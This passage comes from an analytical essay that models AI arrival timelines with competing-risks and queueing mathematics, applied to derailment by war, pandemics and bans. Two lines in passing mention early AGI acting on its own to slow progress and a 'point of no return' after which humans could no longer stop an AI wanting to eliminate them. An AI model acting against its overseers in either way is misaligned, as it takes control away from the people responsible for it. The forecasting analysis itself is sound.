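Derailment occurs within thirty years in 45.1% of futures. It occurs before AI arrives in 18.7% of futures and after AI arrives in the other 26.5%. The shortcut counts the
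second group as failures too, which accounts for the whole gap between 70.2% and 43.7%.

Espuny-Pujol gives an example, adapted from earlier work, in which the size of the error depends on the order of events. Of 100 patients, 30 relapse and 40 die without relapsing over six years. If all the deaths come first, 60 patients are left when the relapses begin, and half of them relapse. An analyst who treats the patients who died as if they had only left the study therefore estimates a relapse risk of 50%, although only 30 of the 100 relapse. If all the relapses come first, the same method correctly gives 30%.

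When the deaths come first, the shortcut multiplies the 50% by the 60% chance of not dying and gets 30%, which is correct. When the relapses come first, 40 of the 70 remaining patients die, so the shortcut multiplies 30% by 3/7 and gets 13%, although the correct answer is still 30%. The shortcut is therefore right if the competing events all come before the event of interest, and its error is largest if they all come afterwards.

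For AI, the shortcut therefore works only if arrivals cluster just before the chosen date. The probability of AI by year 30 does equal the baseline probability multiplied by a derailment factor, but the correct factor is the chance of avoiding derailment *until AI arrives*, averaged over the futures in which AI would arrive within thirty years. In the worked baseline, that chance is 88%, while the shortcut uses 55%. A 2% yearly risk gives an 88% chance of avoiding derailment over 6.3 years, so these futures are effectively exposed to the risk for about six years rather than thirty.

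### Ten factors for 2043

The best-known forecast to multiply derailment factors into a timeline is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023). They entered it in a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. The essay defines "transformative AGI" as AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all economically valuable tasks and do them at human cost or less. It also requires that people are already using the AI at scale.

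Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split the milestone into ten conditions and estimate the probability of each, given the ones before it. They later do the same for 2100.

| Condition | By 2043 | Main reason for the 2043 estimate | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Nobody knows how to build it, but progress is promising and effort is growing | 85% |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% | Many skills take people years and depend on feedback from the real world | Not needed |
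| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and may improve only a hundredfold in 15 years | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Basic tasks remain unsolved after decades, but the trend is positive | 90% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | Easy if AGI needs 100,000 silicon wafers, nearly impossible if it needs a billion | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Fears about jobs, unrest and national security will push governments to act | 90% |
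| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Early AGI might advise people to slow down, or act to slow progress itself | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | A war over Taiwan could cut off most advanced AI chips for years | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | Natural and engineered pandemics each have a 5% chance of causing too long a delay | 95% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | A 10% chance of a depression, half of which would cause too long a delay | 98% |
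| **All ten** | **0.4%** | | **41%** |

The first five factors multiply to 1.06%, and the five interruption factors to 38%. Interruptions therefore lower the estimate from about 1.1% to 0.4%, which brings it below the 1% in the title, but the technical factors alone already make it tiny.

The essay gives the most space to war. Its estimate starts with a forecast by six "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, whose median was a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. If the risk stays constant, this is 36% over fifteen years. Other forecasts put the chance of a great-power or world war at roughly 20–45% by mid-century or sooner. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they would favour the lower forecasts, except that they expect progress towards AGI to make war more likely, because rival states would see it as a threat. They estimate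 a 40% chance of severe war and a 75% chance that such a war delays AGI past the deadline, which gives a 30% chance of derailment.

They cite an estimate that a pandemic as bad as the 1918 influenza has a 1% chance each year, or 18% over twenty years. They lower this to a 5% chance of a long enough delay, since the world might develop vaccines quickly or lose little time. They add another 5% for engineered pandemics, which AI could make easier to cause. They count only one depression in US history that clearly slowed technology, the Great Depression, and treat this as a rate of one every two hundred years. The 70% for regulation is more of a guess. They point to technologies that societies have held back, such as human cloning and nuclear power, but don't derive a rate from them.

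"Derailment" here includes any delay that pushes AGI past 2043, even if progress then resumes. Temporary and permanent derailment have the same effect on a forecast for a single date, but they affect the estimate for 2100 differently. The combined chance of avoiding derailment rises from 38% for 2043 to 72% for 2100, although there is almost four times as long for things to go wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain that a war or pandemic could halt AGI for decades and still leave enough time before 2100. If the 38% instead came from a constant risk of permanent derailment over twenty years, that risk would be 4.9% a year, and the chance of avoiding derailment until 2100 would be about 2%.

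### Did they use the shortcut?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take some account of when an interruption happens, although their table resembles the fixed-date shortcut because it multiplies a 2043 forecast by the chance of no derailment before 2043. They note that an interruption counts only if it happens well before transformative AGI, and they leave some room for late events, for instance by assuming that a quarter of severe wars would not cause a long enough delay. They also expect that if AGI comes by 2043, it will probably come in the last few years of that period. They advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to use substantially lower derailment risks.

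Under that assumption the error is small. If the 38% results from a 4.9% yearly risk over twenty years, and the baseline arrivals are spread evenly over the last five of those years, the correct derailment factor is 43% and the final estimate is 0.45% instead of 0.40%.

The 38% can mislead when applied to a different forecast. Multiplying the worked baseline's twenty-year probability by 38% gives 27%, but the two-clock formula gives 58% with the same 4.9% yearly risk, because most arrivals in the worked baseline come early, leaving less time for derailment. A derailment factor is specific to its baseline. A yearly rate is easier to apply to other forecasts, although it may also need adjusting if fast progress makes interruptions more likely.

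### The dispute over the method

The essay drew long and sometimes sharp criticism online, and the authors answered much of it. Some objections are to the structure of the calculation and others to its input numbers.

One commenter suspected double counting, because the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were links in one causal chain, and thought it better to put all delays into one category. The authors replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent to them, and that they had estimated each risk on the condition that the others did not occur. If they did this correctly, multiplying the probabilities is exact however much the risks overlap, so the objection can only apply to the individual estimates. It also has limited force. If every derailing regulation, pandemic, depression or delay by AI came together with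 a derailing war, the combined factor would be 70% instead of 38%, and the estimate would rise from 0.4% to 0.7%.

A second criticism was that the events are in the wrong order. The authors give the first five conditions about a 1% chance of all being met by 2043. If they are met, it will probably be just before then, leaving hardly any time for a war or pandemic to intervene. So the chance of derailment, given those five conditions, should be far below 62%. The authors replied that they meant the first five factors to give the chance of transformative AGI if nothing derails it, and the other five to give the chance of avoiding derailment in a world that is otherwise on track.

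On this reading the mathematics is sound. The first part is the baseline F(t), and the second is the average chance of reaching the arrival date without derailment. Late arrival makes derailment *more* likely, because the world is exposed to the risk for almost the whole period. The critic's conclusion follows only if one takes "conditional on prior steps" in the essay's table literally, though the table's instructions are to read it that way.

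But the critic's second point still holds after the clarification. When the authors estimate the risks of war, regulation and engineered pandemics, they often assume that AGI already exists or is in sight. They defended this by saying that expensive AGI would come well before transformative AGI. That may be so, but the higher risk should then apply only to the years after AGI comes into sight. Suppose the yearly risk is 2% for the first fifteen years and 6% for the last five, when AGI is in sight. The chance of getting through all twenty years is 55%, but it falls to 30% if the 6% is applied throughout. This is again a problem with the inputs, and the version of the formula that lets the risk change over time solves it.

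Critics also argued that the authors ignored some of their own conditions. The war estimate relies heavily on Taiwan, which should matter much less if the world has massively expanded chip production. The authors called this a great criticism and conceded that they might have anchored too much on where factories are today. Another commenter doubted that depressions would remain as common as in the past once AI was doing much of the work, and thought that perhaps one in ten severe financial crises would derail AGI, rather than one in two. These objections seem to me to push the estimate in the right direction, but not far. Raising the war factor from 70% to 90% brings the total to 0.5%.

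The most frequent complaint was that the essay commits the "multiple-stage fallacy". Listing enough stages, giving each a probability and multiplying can make almost anything look improbable, including things that happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate this objection and mention the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver imagined six stages with a 50% chance each, but a candidate who has survived five of them probably has a better than 50% chance at the sixth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe they avoided this mistake by properly conditioning each stage's probability on the earlier stages, and they offer the 41% for 2100 as evidence that their method can produce high numbers.

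The 2100 estimate is a weak defence of the 2043 estimate because it can't show whether the 2043 factors are too low. It shows only that multiplying high factors gives a high product, which nobody disputed, and it leaves out one of the ten conditions.

A more mathematical form of the complaint is that several of the conditions only need to be good enough in combination, so they aren't separate stages. Better algorithms, for example, can make up for expensive chips. One critic compared the essay to giving a 1 in 32 chance that the sum of five normally distributed numbers will be above its average, because each number has to be above its own average. The true chance is 1 in 2. The authors rejected the comparison because they multiply conditional probabilities. The critic replied that conditioning doesn't help if the conditions aren't all necessary, because AGI can then arrive by routes that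 the product leaves out. This objection to the essay's structure is correct, but how much it matters depends on how far each factor already allows for such trade-offs. The essay's estimate for running costs, for example, considers a wide range of both software needs and hardware progress.

The complaint applies less well to the interruption factors. AI arrives only if it avoids every permanent derailment, and nothing else can compensate for one, so multiplying is correct for these. But most of the essay's derailments would be temporary delays. These are closer to the five numbers in the critic's example, because they add up and cause a miss only if their total exceeds the time to spare. A project with three years to spare can still finish on time after a two-year war or a two-year pandemic, but not after both.

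The objection that changes the estimate most is that the essay includes events that derail AI progress but none that speed it up. A critic called such events "rerailments" and suggested three: an international race to AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an economic boom that floods AI with investment. If each has a 5% chance of putting a world that would otherwise miss 2043 back on track, the chance that at least one does so is 14%. The essay estimates that 99% of worlds are off track, so the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even a 1% chance for each event raises it to 3.3%. The critic granted that rerailments may be much harder than derailments if most off-track worlds miss the date by decades. The authors replied that they had not explicitly given these scenarios any probability, and that doing so was "very reasonable" and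 led to much higher numbers.

A derailment factor can never exceed 100%, so adding one can only lower a forecast. The two-clock formula has the same limitation. Any event that would bring AI forward must already be in the baseline density f(u), and a forecaster who built that baseline by assuming that nothing extreme happens will have left out the extreme events that would speed AI up as well as those that would slow or stop it.

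## Temporary interruptions as random delays

Most of the wars, pandemics and depressions in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's essay would postpone AI rather than prevent it. The simplest way to model a postponement is to draw a random delay and add it to the baseline arrival time. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a five-year delay, whatever the baseline arrival time turns out to be. AI then arrives by year t if its baseline arrival is by year t and there is no delay, or if its baseline arrival is by year t − 5 and there is one:

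F_delay(t) = 0.7 F(t) + 0.3 F(t − 5).

In the worked baseline, the probability of arrival by year ten is 0.7 × 60.5% + 0.3 × 45.8% = 56.1%. It is 32.1% by year five and 78.7% by year thirty. The median rises from 6.0 years to 8.1, and the 90th percentile from 53.6 to 55.2.

A 30% chance of a five-year delay adds 1.5 years on average, but it moves the median by 2.1 years because so many arrivals in the baseline come early. The delay lowers the probability of arrival by year six by 10.7 percentage points, and over the next two years that probability rises by only about five points a year.

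### Why early arrivals get too much delay

An added delay does not depend on when the interruption begins. AI that would arrive next year therefore has the same 30% chance of a five-year delay as AI that would arrive in forty years, although a war in year 20 can delay only the later arrival.

Suppose the 30% is the estimated chance that a major war starts within twenty years. At a constant rate, that is about 1.8% a year. An arrival in year two should then have a 3.5% chance of delay, and an arrival in year fifty a 59% chance. Using 30% for both arrivals greatly overstates the chance of delay for the early one and understates it for the late one.

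The same problem arises with a real forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge work jobs. According to a footnote, these numbers assume no catastrophe and no international pause. Alexander also gives a 40% chance that the US and China agree to a well-designed pause, and thinks a good one could delay AI by 20 to 50 years. A reader might add a 40% chance of a 30-year delay to the forecast, which would cut the probability of arrival by 2045 from 75% to 45%.

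But Alexander's 40% is for a pause at any time before the "point of no return", when humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He puts the median gap between AGI and that point at ten years, so many of these pauses would begin after AGI and could not delay it. If half of them began after AGI, regardless of when AGI arrived, the probability of AGI by 2045 would be 60%. He also thinks pauses are more likely if AI takes longer. That would raise the probability further, because the delays would mostly affect arrivals that were already late.

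Adding a delay does work for a halt that would start today, or for a step after the technical work. For example, if the milestone requires widespread use of AI, regulators might hold up a finished system for several years. Alexander puts the regulatory delay for the driverless-car company Waymo at about five years. Such a delay applies equally to AI that is ready in 2028 or in 2058, unless the rules change in between.

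### Halstead's caps and floors

A random duration can also depend on how long the baseline process takes. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead adjusted the length of the model's takeoff, the time from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. For each simulation run, he drew a maximum length with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and infinity, and shortened any takeoff that exceeded it. With 25% probability, he also set a minimum takeoff length of six months for the run.

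A twelve-year takeoff is thus equally likely to become two, five or ten years long or to stay at twelve, for an average of 7.25 years. A two-month takeoff has a 25% chance of becoming six months long. A one-year takeoff never changes. The order of the two adjustments doesn't matter, because the smallest maximum is longer than the minimum.

If the chance of a takeoff within two years were 40% under the model alone, the caps would raise it to 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 55%. Whatever the model's own distribution, at least a quarter of the adjusted takeoffs last no more than two years, at least half no more than five, and at least three quarters no more than ten. The floor removes a quarter of the takeoffs shorter than six months.

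Halstead added the caps because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and any unprecedented speedup in chip production, which would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. The floor allows for unknown steps that must happen in sequence, which he thought would mostly affect very short takeoffs. He wasn't modelling wars or bans. Lifland and colleagues have since replaced the August forecasts, but the method is still useful to other modellers.

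A floor suits a requirement that can be met in parallel with everything else. If safety tests take six months and can start at the beginning of takeoff, they delay a two-month takeoff by four months and a five-year takeoff not at all. If they can start only once everything else has finished, they add six months to either takeoff, so an added delay is the better model. The caps are random adjustments that can bring AI forward, which a derailment factor can't do.

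### The stop-start model

War and bans are different again, because a slow project has more time to run into them. A stop-start model captures this by treating the baseline arrival time as an amount of work, W, measured in years of uninterrupted progress. Let T now be the actual arrival time. Progress stops during each interruption, then resumes from the same point. While progress continues, interruptions begin at a constant rate λ, and each lasts a random time D.

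For example, a simulation run might require seven years of work, with a first interruption that begins after 4.2 years and lasts 3.1 years. When progress resumes, 2.8 years of work remain. If the next interruption would begin only after another six years of progress, AI arrives first, after 4.2 + 3.1 + 2.8 = 10.1 years.

Now suppose interruptions begin at 6% a year and last five years on average, with an exponential distribution, so that many are short and a few are very long. Applied to the worked baseline, the two models give:

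| | Baseline | 30% chance of a five-year delay | Stop-start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by year 1 | 14.4% | 10.1% | 14.1% |
| By year 5 | 45.8% | 32.1% | 42.3% |
| By year 10 | 60.5% | 56.1% | 55.7% |
| By year 30 | 79.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% |
| Median | 6.0 years | 8.1 years | 7.4 years |
| 90th percentile | 53.6 years | 55.2 years | 70.4 years |

The two models give nearly the same probability for year ten but differ for earlier and later years. The stop-start model lowers the first-year probability by only 0.4 percentage points, because interruptions have had little time to begin. It delays the 90th percentile by almost 17 years, because a project that needs half a century of work will usually be interrupted several times.

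### The average stretch

Over W years of work, λW interruptions begin on average, and each adds E[D], the mean length. The expected arrival time for a given amount of work is therefore

W + λW E[D] = W (1 + λE[D]).

On average, interruptions multiply the time to arrival by 1 + λE[D]. Here the factor is 1 + 0.06 × 5 = 1.3, so the mean arrival time rises from 18.3 years to 23.8. The average delay is about four months for one year of work, 1.5 years for five years of work, and 15 years for fifty years of work.

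Multiplying the baseline's percentiles by 1.3 is fairly accurate for the 90th percentile, giving 69.7 years instead of 70.4, but it puts the median at 7.8 years instead of 7.4. The median is too high because a project with six years of work has a 70% chance of finishing without any interruption, and the average delay comes from the other 30%.

The stretch also hides the difference between many short interruptions and a few long ones. All three of these cases have a stretch of 1.3:

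| Interruptions | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 30 | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year, mean length 1 year | 40.0% | 55.2% | 75.0% | 7.8 years | 69.9 years |
| 6% a year, mean length 5 years | 42.3% | 55.7% | 75.0% | 7.4 years | 70.4 years |
| 1% a year, mean length 30 years | 45.0% | 58.8% | 76.4% | 6.3 years | 70.6 years |

The risk of a rare thirty-year collapse barely moves the median, whereas frequent one-year disruptions delay it by almost two years. The 90th percentiles happen to be close together here, but the 99th percentiles are about 170 years in the first case and 195 in the last.

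The model so far doesn't let one interruption begin during another. Queueing researchers compare this with a type of particle counter that can't register a new particle while it is still processing the last one. But a pandemic may break out during a ban. If interruptions begin at 6% per *calendar* year and can overlap, progress resumes only when none is left, and the average stretch becomes exp(0.3) = 1.35. If each new interruption instead waits for the current one to end and then runs its full length, the stretch is 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43. The choice makes little difference when interruptions are rare and short, but it matters a lot when λE[D] approaches one, since progress would eventually stop for good with interruptions laid end to end.

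Some interruptions only slow progress. Baykal-Gürsoy, Figueroa-Candia and Duan (2024), in *Completion times of jobs on two-state service processes and their asymptotic behavior*, analyse a machine that works at reduced speed during interruptions. If a chip embargo halved the speed of AI research, an average cycle at the rates used above would have 16.7 years at full speed and five at half speed, so 21.7 calendar years would contain 19.2 years' worth of full-speed work. A long project would then take about 1.13 times as long as it would without interruptions, compared with 1.3 times if research stopped completely during them.

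### The full distribution

The average gives little information about percentiles, but the whole distribution has a compact formula. It uses the Laplace transform, which for a random time X is the average of exp(−sX). This equals the chance that X comes before an independent event that occurs at a constant rate s. Let L(s) be the transform of the work W, and M(s) the transform of an interruption's length D.

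For a given amount of work w, the arrival time is w plus the lengths of all the interruptions. The work contributes a factor exp(−sw), and each interruption a factor M(s). The number of interruptions follows a Poisson distribution with mean λw, and averaging M(s)ⁿ over that distribution gives exp(−λw(1 − M(s))). The product of the two exponentials is exp(−w[s + λ(1 − M(s))]). Averaging over all possible amounts of work then gives

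E[exp(−sT)] = L(s + λ(1 − M(s))).

The slope of this function at s = 0 gives the mean again, E[W](1 + λE[D]).

If every interruption lasts forever, M(s) = 0 for any positive s, and the formula becomes L(s + λ). This is the transform of exp(−λu)f(u), the density of arrivals under a yearly risk of permanent derailment. The chance of no arrival is 1 − L(λ), which is 23.1% for the worked baseline with a risk of 2% a year.

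The same formula covers a mixture of temporary and permanent interruptions. If interruptions begin at 6% a year and one in three is permanent, the rate of permanent derailment is 2% per year of progress, so the chance that AI never arrives is again 23.1%. The temporary ones delay AI but don't change whether it eventually arrives. A long pause might belong partly in both groups, because humanity could destroy itself before the pause ends. In his essay, Alexander gives a 5% chance each that this happens through biological weapons, nuclear weapons or some form of social decline during a thirty-year pause. If these risks are independent, about 14% of such pauses would never end in a restart.

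A pause is more dangerous for AI's eventual arrival when a separate risk of permanent derailment continues through it. Suppose that risk is 2% per calendar year, and that the temporary interruptions still begin at 6% a year and last five years on average. The chance that AI ever arrives is the chance that T comes before the derailing event, which is the transform at s = 0.02. For interruptions with a mean of five years, M(0.02) = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.02) = 0.909. The argument of L is therefore 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.091 = 0.0255, and the chance of arrival is

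L(0.0255) = 0.5 × 0.30/0.3255 + 0.5 × 0.03/0.0555 = 73.1%.

Without the temporary interruptions it was 76.9%, so longer exposure to the permanent risk raises the never share by almost four points.

To turn a transform into probabilities by date, a modeller usually needs a computer. Baykal-Gürsoy and colleagues have found a numerical procedure called De Hoog's algorithm efficient, though no single procedure works well for every distribution. Simulation is often easier. But when work and interruptions both have exponential distributions, the answer is a sum of two exponentials. In a world with arrival rate a and mean interruption length 1/r, their rates are the two solutions of

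x² − (a + λ + r)x + ar = 0.

For the worked baseline with λ = 0.06 and r = 0.2, the survival curves are

- fast world: 0.426 exp(−0.144t) + 0.574 exp(−0.416t)
- slow world: 0.969 exp(−0.0224t) + 0.031 exp(−0.268t).

Averaging the two gives the stop-start results above.

### Jobs on unreliable machines

This mathematics comes from queueing theory, where the "work" is a job and the interruptions are breakdowns of the machine that processes it. Pramod (2010), in *On Queues with Interruptions and Repeat or Resumption of Service*, traces it to a 1958 paper by White and Christie, who showed that a breakdown has the same effect as the arrival of a higher-priority job. This equivalence is useful for modelling AI, since a government that takes over data centres for a war effort interrupts AI work much as a higher-priority job would.

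Gaver (1962), in *A waiting line with interrupted service, including priorities*, derived the transform of a job's completion time, including interruptions whose lengths follow any distribution. Keilson (1962), in *Queues Subject to Service Interruption*, studied the whole queue when interrupted jobs either continue or start again. Kernane (2009), in *A Single Server Retrial Queue with Different Types of Server Interruptions*, quotes a later formula from Fiems and colleagues that covers both kinds of interruption. If no interruptions force a restart, the formula reduces to L(s + λ(1 − M(s))).

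Queueing theorists had to specify what happens to an interrupted job, which AI forecasters rarely do. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three rules. Under "resume", the job continues from where it stopped. Under "replace", the machine takes up a different job drawn from the same distribution. Under "restart", it starts the same job again from the beginning. A program that saves its intermediate results can resume after a crash, but an interrupted file download may have to restart.

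### What survives an interruption

The stop-start model assumes that all progress survives an interruption. This seems reasonable for a two-year ban, after which the papers, chips and most of the researchers would still be there, but it is less obvious for a nuclear war.

Suppose AI needs ten years of work and interruptions begin at 10% a year. If each one destroys all progress, AI needs ten *consecutive* years without an interruption, and any given attempt has a chance of exp(−1) = 36.8% of getting them. That takes 2.72 attempts on average, of which 1.72 fail. A failed attempt lasts 4.2 years on average, so the expected total is 10 + 1.72 × 4.2 = 17.2 years. The general formula for w years of work is

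(exp(λw) − 1)/λ.

The total counts only years of work, including work that is later lost. If interruptions last five years on average, multiplying the total by the stretch of 1.5 gives 25.8 calendar years. If no progress were lost, the result would be 15 calendar years.

Restarting adds far more time as the amount of work grows. With the same 10% risk, twenty years of work takes an average of 64 working years, and thirty takes 191. Saving results along the way avoids most of the added time. If ten years of work consists of two five-year stages, and an interruption destroys only the current stage, the average falls from 17.2 working years to 13.0. With ten one-year stages, it falls to 10.5.

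Some interruptions would destroy progress only if they lasted long enough. In Pramod's model, a service resumes where it stopped if the interruption is shorter than a time limit, and starts over if it is longer. One of his examples is a course of antibiotics, which a patient can continue after a short gap but must restart after missing several days. Similarly, an AI company might keep its staff through a two-year halt, but a thirty-year halt could leave nobody who had ever trained a large model.

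*A Mixed-Priority Queue with Applications to the Analysis of Real-Time Systems* adds a setup time, which the machine must spend after an interruption before it can continue the job. For AI, this might be the time to rehire researchers and repair data centres. The table compares these assumptions for ten years of work, with a 10% yearly risk and interruptions that last five years on average:

| What happens after an interruption | Average calendar time |
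|---|---|
| Progress resumes at once | 15.0 years |
| Progress resumes after one year of setup | 16.0 years |
| Progress resumes, except after interruptions longer than ten years, which force a full restart | 16.1 years |
| The current five-year stage starts again | 19.5 years |
| Everything starts again | 25.8 years |

The setup figure holds only if nothing interrupts the setup. Only about one interruption in seven lasts longer than ten years, so the time limit adds little. A forecaster who thinks most knowledge would survive can therefore use the ordinary stop-start model without much error, provided the project is fairly short.

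Asmussen and colleagues prove that if the amount of work has no upper limit, restarting after interruptions always gives the completion time a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a very long wait falls more slowly than any exponential. They also show that the mean becomes infinite, roughly, when long jobs are at least as common as long periods without an interruption. Baykal-Gürsoy and colleagues credit Gaver with first noticing that the mean may not exist, and find that heavy tails can persist even if the machine keeps working slowly during interruptions.

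In the slow world of the worked baseline, the amount of work has an exponential distribution with a rate of 3% a year. With interruptions at 6% a year, long jobs are more common than long periods without interruptions, and the mean time to AI is infinite. The probability that AI has not yet arrived eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so it only halves when the time quadruples. AI still arrives in the end, and the median is finite, but a simulated mean would keep growing as the modeller added more runs.

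This result depends on what the 3% means. As Pramod notes of White and Christie's model, exponential service times make it impossible to tell whether an interrupted job resumes or repeats. With a constant arrival rate, the time already spent doesn't change the chance of arrival in the next year. If the 3% is the yearly chance that someone happens upon a missing idea, there is no accumulated progress to lose, and a restart adds no delay beyond the interruption itself. If it instead describes ignorance about a fixed amount of work, an interruption that destroys everything means doing the same work again, which leads to the infinite mean. We can't tell from the worked baseline which reading is right, because both give the same curve when there are no interruptions.

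Restarts are further complicated when the risk changes over time. *Sequencing, task failures, and capacity* (2025) explains that each new attempt at a job has exactly the same probabilities as the first when breakdowns occur at a constant rate, but not when the rate varies. For example, if a five-year effort has to start again after the yearly risk has risen from 5% to 20%, its chance of finishing without an interruption falls from 78% to 37%.

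### Catching up afterwards

If no work is lost, a one-year halt in research can delay AI by less than a year. Chips and data centres may keep accumulating during the halt, so researchers would have more computing power when they return than when they stopped.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the takeoff from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI in a way that makes this effect easy to calculate. The takeoff takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. Compute therefore quadruples during a one-year halt at the outset, and an AI company that then devotes its usual share of compute to research starts at twice the original speed.

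If research speed doubles every 12 months, the takeoff requires 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units of work, where one unit is the amount done in the first year at full speed. If work begins in month 12, it finishes when 2^(t/12) = 2 + 1.83, which is month 23.2. Without the halt it would finish in month 18, so the one-year halt delays the end of the takeoff by only 5.2 months.

A halt partway through the takeoff leaves less work to speed up afterwards. If it begins after a year of progress, the remaining six months of work take 3.3 months, and the takeoff finishes 9.3 months late, in month 27.3.

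Catching up is partly a choice, and Gan proposes that the company use the extra compute for safety research instead. Because it started a year late, it can follow its original research schedule with one eighth of its compute rather than one half. Every milestone then comes exactly a year late, as in the stop-start model.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds a similar effect between rivals, with the time needed to catch up falling from 12 months at the start of a pause that both sides observe to 5.7 months after two years of compliance. Lengthening the pause therefore doesn't postpone what follows by the same amount if one side later abandons the agreement and races ahead.

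Competition can also shorten an interruption. Gan cites estimates by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. If AI built in any country counts as reaching the milestone, a ten-year ban in the leading country alone would delay the frontier by about a year. After that, progress would continue at the rival's pace, which might be slower. If only AI built in the leading country counts, the same ban could delay the milestone by the full ten years.

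Alexander expects even an agreement between the US and China to weaken over time, because technical progress would eventually let small groups outside their control race ahead. He therefore prefers a slowdown to a complete stop. A model based on his view would treat the length of a legal pause as an upper limit on the delay D and assume that some work continues during the pause.

The simplest way to include catch-up in a stop-start model is to shorten the interruptions. If researchers always recover half of the lost time, a five-year halt counts as a 2.5-year halt, and the average stretch in the worked example falls from 1.3 to 1.15. But this is appropriate only for interruptions that leave the chip supply intact. After a war that destroys chip factories, research may well resume more slowly than before.

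### A closing window

A temporary halt delays AI by more than its own length if it falls in unusually productive years. Suppose AI needs six units of work, and the world can do one unit a year for the next three years and half a unit a year after that. Without an interruption, the world does three units by year three and the remaining three over the next six years, so AI arrives in year nine.

Suppose a halt takes up two of the first three years. Only one unit is complete by year three, and the remaining five take ten years, so AI arrives in year 13. The two-year halt causes a four-year delay because the world has to make up two units of lost work at half a unit a year.

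The same calculation applies when the world catches up after a halt. The delay is the work missed during the halt divided by the speed at which the world later makes it up. It is shorter than the halt if progress is then faster than it would have been during the halt, and longer if progress is slower.

Growth in compute may provide such a window. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete, assuming that better algorithms depend on compute for experiments. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. To test its model, the paper compares AI systems of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The logarithm of task length rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the line is about the same for both families, as the model predicts.

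This supports the part of the model about training compute, but it doesn't test whether algorithmic progress would slow in the same proportion. The model also assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software ever faster without needing more compute. If AI can do that, progress could be faster in later years even after compute growth slows, and the window would matter much less.

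The calculation also assumes that the window closes on a fixed date. That makes sense if investors will fund rapid growth only until, say, 2029, whatever happens to research before then. But growth might instead slow because each further increase in compute costs more. If a halt also stops investment, the cheaper increases will still be available afterwards. In the example, the world would then still complete its first three units at full speed, and a two-year halt would delay AI by two years, to year 11.

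With a fixed date, the timing of an interruption matters as much as its length. A two-year halt that begins in year five, after the window has closed, also delays arrival only to year 11. The ordinary stop-start model would treat this halt the same as the one that delayed arrival to year 13, because the model tracks how much work remains but not how quickly the world can do it in a given year.

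## A fixed share of futures in which AI never arrives

Wars and bans begin on some date, and AI that arrives before then escapes them. Other obstacles have no date. If no computer program can do what the milestone requires, that is already true today, and it rules out arrival next year as firmly as arrival in forty years. A mixture model suits this kind of doubt. It sets aside a never share, π, at the outset and spreads the remaining probability over time exactly as the baseline does:

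F(t) = (1 − π) F₀(t),

where F₀ is the baseline's cumulative probability.

A 2% yearly risk of permanent derailment gave the worked baseline a never share of 23.1%. The table compares that yearly risk with a mixture model that has the same never share. (The last column puts the whole never share in the slow world.)

| | Baseline | 2% yearly risk | 23.1% never share | 23.1%, all in the slow world |
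|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by year 5 | 45.8% | 44.0% | 35.2% | 42.6% |
| By year 10 | 60.5% | 56.8% | 46.5% | 54.5% |
| By year 30 | 79.7% | 70.2% | 61.2% | 65.9% |
| Eventually | 100% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Median | 6.0 years | 6.7 years | 12.9 years | 7.4 years |

The fixed share more than doubles the median, while the yearly risk barely changes it. A fixed share removes 23.1% of arrivals in every year, including the first, so it lowers the chance of AI within a year from 14.4% to 11.1%. The yearly risk lowers that chance only to 14.3%. A forecaster who worries about future wars but models them with a fixed share therefore makes AI in the next few years look much less likely than the risk of war justifies.

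The new median is the time at which F(t) = 0.5, or equivalently F₀(t) = 0.5/(1 − π). With π = 23.1%, the right-hand side is 65.0%, which the baseline reaches after 12.9 years. As π approaches one half, the median moves further into the baseline's tail. It is 7.8 years with a never share of 10%, 18.9 years with 30%, and 36.6 years with 40%. Once π exceeds one half, 0.5/(1 − π) is above 100%, so there is no median. Two forecasters who agree completely about the technology, but put the never share at 30% and 40%, will publish medians almost 18 years apart.

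### Which futures are the impossible ones?

The formula applies the same never share to fast and slow worlds, which is often hard to defend. If current methods suffice in the fast world, AI is possible there. Doubts about whether AI is possible should therefore apply only to the slow world, where some important idea is missing and may not exist.

The last column of the table makes this assumption. A little under half of the slow worlds never reach the milestone, and the fast worlds are unaffected. The never share is still 23.1% overall, but the median is 7.4 years instead of 12.9. This is close to the result for a yearly risk, which also prevents arrival mostly in the slow worlds. A forecaster who uses a mixture model therefore needs to state both the size of the never share and which futures it comes from.

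### Patients who never relapse

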